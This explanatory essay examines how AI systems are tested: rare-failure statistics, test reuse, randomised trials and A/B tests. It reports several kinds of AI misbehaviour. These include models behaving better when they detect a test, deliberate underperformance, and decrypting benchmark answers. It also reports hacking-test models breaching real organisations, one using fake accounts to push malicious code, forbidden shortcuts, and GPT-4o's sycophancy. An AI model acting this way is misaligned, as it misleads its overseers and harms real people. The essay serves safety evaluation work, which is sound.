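Suppose the agent makes a mistake on payment 9,000, the programmers fix it, and the last 1,000 payments go well. The bank has 1,000 clean tests of the new version, not 9,999. A fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the software. The bank can count the earlier clean tests only if it has a good argument that the fix could not have changed their results. That may be possible for ordinary code with well-separated parts, but it is much harder after retraining a neural network, because retraining can change the output for any input.

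Car companies face the same problem when they add up miles across software versions. If a company drives 275 million miles without a death but divides them equally among 50 versions, the latest version has driven only 5.5 million. On its own, that record is compatible with a death rate 50 times that of human drivers.

A gradual release, in which each clean stage justifies a larger one, doesn't solve this. Even if the software never changes, someone who started with no view about how safe the cars are should expect, after any distance without a death, a roughly even chance of one before the total mileage doubles. Starting small limits the harm if the cars turn out to be dangerous, but it still puts other road users at risk.

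Sometimes a team doesn't know that its system has changed. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) tracks the scores of an AI interviewer over several months. The largest shift came seven weeks after the last recorded update to the live product. The change log was not detailed enough to show whether the update took time to have its full effect, someone made an unrecorded change, or the agent started interviewing different people.

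### Failures that the oracle misses

If the bank's checks catch only half of all wrong payments, 10,000 apparently clean tests put the upper bound on the failure rate at 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the checks never catch a particular kind of mistake, such as paying a forged invoice, no number of tests will reveal it.

Large test runs make this worse because people can't check millions of results. For language models, the oracle is often another language model. Angell and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers they don't recognise. An oracle can also report failures that didn't happen. After one large update to the AI interviewer, the scores suggested a new kind of failure, but a defect in the recordings could have produced the same scores.

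### Reusing tests, and attackers

Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so it has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If the developers build 20 equally unreliable versions and test each on a new sample, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean record. They might then release that version and report only its result.

Using the same 10,000 payments each time is worse, because the developers can fix the specific mistakes those payments reveal. Eventually the agent passes every test, but the rule of three no longer applies because the developers have fitted the agent to the sample. The bank can avoid this by keeping back a fresh sample and using it once, on the final version. If the agent fails and the developers change it, they need another fresh sample.

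The rule also gives little protection against people who look for failures on purpose. A request that makes the agent pay the wrong account might come up once in a billion ordinary payments, but a thief who discovers it can send it every time. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers can rule out misuse only if they are better than the attackers at finding weaknesses. Testers can't easily know whether they are, because better tools can raise a model's score, as with SWE-bench Verified. Better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on one type of security flaw from 5% to 71%.

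### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A pass-or-fail test discards information. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9999% of the time and one that refuses it 90% of the time will both usually pass a single test, although the second is much more likely to fail.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures across many more questions than they tested. They first estimate the probability that the model will give a harmful answer to each test question. In a set of 1,000 questions, the highest probability is a rough estimate for the worst question in 1,000, and the tenth highest is a rough estimate for the worst in 100. The researchers plot the ten highest probabilities against their rarity, fit a straight line, and extend it to forecast the probability for the worst question in 100,000. The points follow a straight line only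 when each probability *p* is converted to −log(−log *p*), a scale that comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample.

They tried this on Claude models from 2024, with questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure. To save computing time, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most of the experiments. Angell and colleagues measure the probability of any harmful answer, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. They alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, then give each harmful answer less weight according to how much the alteration raised its probability. This method requires access to the model's weights.

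Both groups tested their forecasts on the same kind of questions they had started from. Jones and colleagues generated all their questions in the same way and did not study attackers who adapt. Angell and colleagues split reworded questions at random into two sets, so different wordings of the same question probably ended up in both sets.

The method did worse in a newer test on real messages. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

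Their analysis gives two reasons a forecast can be too low. The true risk may curve above the straight line, or real use may include a rare and dangerous kind of message that is missing from the test set. Redrawing the line can't fix the second problem if the common messages reveal little about the rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest training the model itself so that its risks follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. The score in the game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model revealed the password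 in 388 of them, and the trained model in none.

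## When a model can tell it is being tested

The sampling arithmetic holds only if the bank's agent treats test payments like real ones. The agent may treat them differently if something reveals the test, such as an invented supplier or an account that receives only round sums. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If an agent behaves well only when it detects a test, ten thousand more tests of the same kind will not reveal its bad behavior.

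### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a pass should change the bank's mind. Suppose the bank starts with a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe, and every safe agent passes the test. If the test misses a share *m* of unsafe agents, the chance that an agent is unsafe after passing is:

0.05 × *m* / (0.05 × *m* + 0.95)

A test that catches 95% of unsafe agents has an *m* of 0.05, so a pass lowers the chance that the agent is unsafe from 5% to about 0.3%. If unsafe agents usually spot the test and it catches only 10% of them, *m* is 0.9 and the bank learns almost nothing from a pass, which lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

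Repeating the weak test helps only if the repeats catch unsafe agents that earlier tests missed. If each new test caught 10% of the unsafe agents that had passed all the earlier ones, the chance that an agent is unsafe would fall to about 0.2% after thirty passes. But if an agent that recognizes one test recognizes them all, that chance stays at 4.5%.

The bank can't tell from the results which of these is happening. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that no one can work out the gap between tested and deployed behaviour from test scores alone. An agent that never misbehaves gets the same score as one that misbehaves only outside tests. The bank therefore needs to know how easily the model detects tests and how its behaviour changes when it does.

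### How well models spot a test

In May 2025, Needham and colleagues published an early measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to classify them. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Konrad and colleagues report that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans.

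*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It tested 12 models with up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 is not a clean measure of progress. The choice of questions alone could change a model's score by up to 0.08. The model that produced the transcripts also mattered, since every judge found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

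Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can recognize a test when asked might never consider the question unprompted. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

OpenAI found a much larger difference. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 its own transcripts, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, and GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.12% of these replays as tests.

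Replaying is harder for agents, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. To replay its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. It then used a third model to judge which session in each pair was real and which was simulated. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the second model had access to records of the original session and the code as it stood at the time, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A bank could similarly replay last month's invoices against a simulated payment system.

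### What models do differently

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that this often happens. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. A test that the model recognises would therefore make it look safer than it is.

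Anthropic now measures whether a model can tell it is being tested, and reports the results in the system cards (safety reports) that it publishes with new models. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs in the model's internal activity that the model was treating the audit as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The omission is serious, because an audit with a 43% rate could catch nearly every unsafe model or hardly any.

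Counting how often a model mentions the test is even less reliable. According to Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests, or it may have noticed just as many but mentioned fewer.

A more direct approach is to tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but any company could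 run the same comparison on its own tests.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and naming the wrong purpose had the opposite effect to naming the right one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning.

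This error can make a failed test weak evidence that an agent is unsafe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents are unsafe, and the bank's test catches 95% of unsafe agents but also fails 20% of safe ones. About 48 unsafe agents and 190 safe ones fail, so only a fifth of the agents that fail are unsafe. The bank should find out why an agent failed before rejecting it, especially if the alternative is a payment process that makes more mistakes.

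### Deliberate underperformance

A model could appear safe on a test for a dangerous skill by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Konrad and colleagues cite work by van der Weij and colleagues, who showed that people can prompt or train a model to underperform only on tests of dangerous capabilities. This shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that models do it on their own. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites recent results in which models showed less ability on tests that seemed to be about safety than on tests of capability.

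Training a model on a task can sometimes force it to reveal a hidden skill. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this works only where people can supply correct examples, so it can't reveal skill at a kind of attack that no human has discovered. They are also sceptical of honeypots, which are staged chances to misbehave. If the bank leaves an apparently unguarded account within the agent's reach and the agent empties it, the bank has found a problem. But if the agent leaves the money alone, it may be trustworthy or may have recognised the trap.

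Awareness of being tested can raise a capability score as well as lower it. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Passes obtained this way are little evidence of the model's skill at finding facts.

Making tests more realistic may not be enough, because a misaligned model might behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. Brazilek and Ornament suggest exploiting that uncertainty by making real use look more like a test. This safeguard might prevent some harm, but it would give the bank no evidence about whether the agent is safe. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents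 are also weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model got into a live database. Another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*.

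In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

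A hacking test requires a model to break into a simulated company, so success shows skill but reveals little about what the model would do to a real one. These models went further by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A model that mistakes real use for a test may therefore be more dangerous than one that never thinks about tests. GPT-5.2 labelled about one in twenty real conversations as tests, so such mistakes may not be rare.

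Of the models in the first three incidents, only the most recent recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning against drawing firm conclusions from this, because the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. Three cases are too few to show that newer models are safer.

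In a separate incident, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For example, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. If it came from awareness, it might disappear in real use.

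Testers ran these tests with the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off to see what the models could do. Running such a test is itself a use of the system, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the containment is good enough. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing only after adding tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). But AISI had provided internet access because real attackers have it, so a more closed test may be easier for a model to recognise and may understate what the model can do.

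### Evidence from inside the model

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that better behavioural tests can't fully solve the problem. A model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as a model that never had one, so no amount of good behaviour can show that a hidden objective is absent. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and are often adequate for measuring bias or robustness.

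One proposal is to add three kinds of evidence from a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while producing its output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and estimates whether, say, the model is being deceptive. Activation patching tests whether activations cause a behaviour by copying them from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. The third kind compares a model's internals before and after training.

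Probes can detect things that don't appear in a model's output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Seth and Sankarapu cite much better results for detecting deception, with probes catching 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

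Even that error rate would be a problem in a system that is rarely deceptive. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. It could still help in choosing which responses a person should check.

Detecting a problem is also different from fixing it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazard information in a model's internals and the model acting on it in its output. So a hospital could not assume that a model would warn a patient about a hazard just because a probe had found it in the model's activations.

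This result is a good argument against treating internal evidence as proof of safe behaviour, but it doesn't defeat Seth and Sankarapu's proposal. They want probes mainly to detect what the output conceals, and a detector is useful when the gap between internals and output is large. A probe's finding does need a follow-up test, such as activation patching, to show whether the information it found affects what the model does.

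The value of a clean probe result, like that of a clean test, depends on what share of unsafe models the probe would catch. Suppose the bank's weak test has left a 4.5% chance that its agent is unsafe. A clean result would cut this to about 0.2% if the probe catches 95% of the unsafe agents that pass the test, but only to 2.3% if it catches half. Researchers can measure the catch rate on deception they have staged or already know about, but it may be lower for an objective that nobody has thought to look for.

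Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone. The methods also require access to the model's weights or activations, which independent testers rarely have. A bank that uses a model over the internet can't run a probe on it and would have to rely on the developer or an outside reviewer with deeper access.

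## Randomised trials and A/B tests

A bank can measure what happens when its staff use a model, even if it can't look inside the model. Suppose its clerks check payments and can choose whether to use an AI assistant. Experienced clerks let through 2 wrong payments in every 1,000 and new clerks let through 6, with or without the assistant. But 80% of the clerks who choose the assistant are experienced, compared with 20% of those who don't. The clerks with the assistant therefore average 2.8 wrong payments per 1,000 and the others average 5.2, so the assistant appears to cut errors by almost half even though it has no effect.

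The bank could adjust for experience, since it knows how long each clerk has worked there, but not for things it has never recorded, such as how careful each clerk is. A randomised trial avoids this problem by using chance to decide which people use a system, or which cases it is used on, and then comparing outcomes. Chance tends to spread careful and careless clerks evenly across the two groups, along with every other difference, including those nobody has thought of. The groups can still differ by luck, but statisticians can calculate how big such a difference is likely to be.

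A randomised trial also measures how people respond to the system. A clerk with a good assistant might catch more errors, or might stop checking properly because the assistant is usually right. A benchmark score for the assistant measures neither effect. Analysts normally compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, so clerks who were given the assistant but ignored it stay in the assistant group. Excluding them would make the result depend partly on which clerks chose to use the assistant.

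### Breast screening in Sweden

A trial tests an AI system in a specific intended use. In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The Swedish MASAI trial tested an alternative in which an AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas in the images.

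Next, the researchers have to choose the main outcome before they see any results. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever looked best. MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting the cancers found at screening would have been quicker, but that number also goes up if the AI finds growths that would never have harmed anyone.

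The AI was meant to save radiologists' time, so it only had to be "non-inferior" to two human readers. In this trial, that meant it could not be worse by more than a stated margin of 20%.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. The first results came long before the main one. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that in the full group the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

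The main result did not appear until January 2026, when *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by describing the 12% difference as an established reduction.

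Screening with AI found 338 cancers, 76 more than the 262 found in the control group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 may be due to chance, some would probably have come to light after the two years were up, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because if the AI found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in those women next time.

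The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. England has begun recruiting for a larger study called EDITH, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives its size as nearly 700,000 women over three years.

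### Chatbots and their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led trial of whether chatbots help members of the public who ask about their symptoms. These users have no comparable training to the radiologists in MASAI, who were trained to read the images that the AI had scored.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might suggest. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group. People in the control group could use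 whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming conditions.

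Information got lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many participants then didn't pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, about two-thirds of which were wrong. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

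Cheaper tests without human participants would have missed most of this. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to real people's scores.

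Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis in advance, so readers can see what changed. A technical fault forced them to replace 98 participants, and they switched from a fixed number of people per group to 600 responses per group. Neither change seems likely to explain such large gaps. A bigger limitation is that the participants weren't actually ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms differently. The models also date from 2024. Current models are much more capable and may be better at asking for missing details, but exam scores don't measure that skill, so the trial would have to be repeated to find out.

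### Developers with and without AI

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 to see whether AI made experienced programmers faster. The trial randomised tasks instead of people (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

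Fixing the tasks first prevents a misleading result. Other studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, but AI can increase both without getting more done, for example by writing longer code. Randomising by task also means each developer works both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers affect the result less.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the saving had been 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings. A company that only asked its programmers whether AI was saving them time would have concluded that it was, when it was slowing them down.

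Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. The developers knew their large, mature projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* as severe enough to require a new design.

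Some developers refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another never completed any of the tasks for which the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

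Random assignment makes the groups comparable only for the tasks that people submit and finish. The tasks missing from this study were those on which AI was likely to help most. In the raw estimates, AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) thinks the real savings were probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of their size.

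Asking people how much AI helps them is no substitute for measuring it. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

One alternative is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. In a pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody has to give up AI in this design, but it can't measure how much AI helps compared with having none. The pilot also covered only one task.

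### Similar tasks and newer versions

A result can fail to carry over from one task to another, even with the same people and model. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants. AI improved speed and quality on many consulting tasks, but on one complex managerial task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

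A firm that ran a trial on only the first kind of task would probably have approved AI for consulting in general. The consultants couldn't be relied on to notice which tasks the AI did badly, since they did worse on those tasks with it than without it. A trial therefore supports a decision only about the tasks it covered. Before extending the decision to a task that merely looks similar, the firm should at least test a sample of that work.

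Changes to the model cause a similar problem. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, more than a year before the trial's main result came out. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. Version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7.

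The new version was no better on interval cancers, MASAI's main outcome. It gave the top score to 89 of the 200 interval cancers, compared with 90 for the old version, although 23 cancers rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. The new version also gave the top score to more of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had called back for a false alarm, 963 compared with 774.

Running an updated system on stored images is quick and can reveal a bad update, but it can't show how radiologists would act on the new scores. They might call back more healthy women. If the update doesn't change the workflow and performs at least as well as the old version on stored images, it seems reasonable for a hospital to keep relying on the trial while monitoring its recall rate. A hospital that wanted the new version to replace the remaining radiologist would need a new trial, because MASAI kept at least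 one human reader for every examination.

The people who use an AI system and the alternatives to it change too. Radiologists may come to rely on the AI more after several years with it, and patients who use a search engine instead may now get an AI answer at the top of the results. Trial results go out of date at different rates, so no single time limit suits them all.

### How many users an A/B test needs

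Software companies can get results much faster with A/B tests, because they can randomly give their live users the old or the new version of a product. Speed helps only if the test includes enough people. A common rule for the number needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups and *d* is the difference the company wants to be able to detect. The rule gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

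The 16 comes from how large the true difference, *d*, has to be compared with chance variation. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the test to reach significance 80% of the time, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance of reaching it. Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

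Suppose an update to a chatbot raises the rate of serious harm from 1.0 to 1.5 per 10,000 users. Then *p* is 0.000125 and *d* is 0.00005, so the company needs about 800,000 users in each group. It should expect roughly 80 cases of serious harm with the old version and 120 with the new one.

User approval is far easier to measure. To detect a rise in the share of users who approve of an answer from 50% to 51%, the company needs only about 40,000 users per group. In a test of that size, the same harmful update would cause about 6 cases of serious harm, compared with 4 under the old version, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A test large enough to measure whether users like an update can therefore be far too small to detect whether it seriously harms them.

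The rule also shows why MASAI couldn't confirm a reduction in interval cancers. Detecting a difference as small as the one it observed would take nearly 600,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as it had. Even EDITH would be too small if it split its participants equally between two groups.

When a test finds no significant increase in harm, the company should ask how large an increase it could have missed. It can follow MASAI and decide beforehand how much extra harm would be unacceptable, then release the update only if the confidence interval rules that out. But this works only for harms that the company records, and a chatbot's logs may not show that a user followed bad medical advice and ended up in hospital.

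### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, even though the update had done well in an A/B test. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

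OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this got through. The company combined several changes that had each looked useful separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the company ran offline tests, which don't involve live users, in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

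Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

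The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger A/B test would probably have made matters worse by giving OpenAI more confidence in the same favourable ratings. People often like being agreed with, so sycophancy can raise a model's ratings. Konrad and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people sometimes preferred sycophantic answers, and by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing. The A/B test was also a poor independent check on the training because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval in training would be expected to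 get good ratings in the test.

The other problem was that users can give a flattering answer a thumbs-up within seconds, while the damage from quitting a job on a chatbot's encouragement, or from growing dependent on it, may take months to appear. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. MASAI had to follow women for two years because interval cancers take that long to appear, and collecting more data on the day of the screening would not have shortened the wait.

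When its testers felt that the model was slightly off, OpenAI would have done better to delay the release and measure the problem, for example by checking how often each version endorsed an obviously bad plan. That would have needed only a set of scripted conversations and a few days. Outsiders can't tell whether the feeling alone was reason enough to block the update, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how often testers feel this way and turn out to be wrong. If that happens with most updates, acting on every such feeling would block many good ones.

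After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It also committed to blocking releases on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. These changes are sensible, but a test for sycophancy won't detect other harmful behaviour that users like.

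### Testing on people who have not agreed to it

Participants in the Oxford trial gave informed consent, and a university ethics committee approved the study. People in an ordinary A/B test have usually only accepted a company's general terms of service, and they may never find out which version they had.

Defenders of A/B testing point out that a company can release an update to everyone without asking for consent. They argue that this is also an experiment, but one that exposes more people and has no control group to reveal any harm, so it would be odd to require consent only when a company compares versions. This is a good argument when the company honestly expects the update to be an improvement and the worst likely outcome is a slightly less useful product.

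The argument is weaker when the company already suspects a serious harm. In the example with 800,000 users per group, the new version causes about 40 extra cases of serious harm during the test, and the company learns of the danger only after users have been harmed. Medical researchers would normally have to tell participants about such a risk, and would set rules for stopping the trial early. A chatbot's users may also include children and people in a mental health crisis, who are more likely to be hurt and less able to judge the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

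A company can look for warning signs that come before the harm, such as replies that encourage someone to stop taking medication, and stop the test if those signs become more frequent. Because the signs are more common than the harm, the company can detect a problem while exposing fewer people. It can also ask for volunteers. OpenAI said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some releases, for users who want to give direct feedback.

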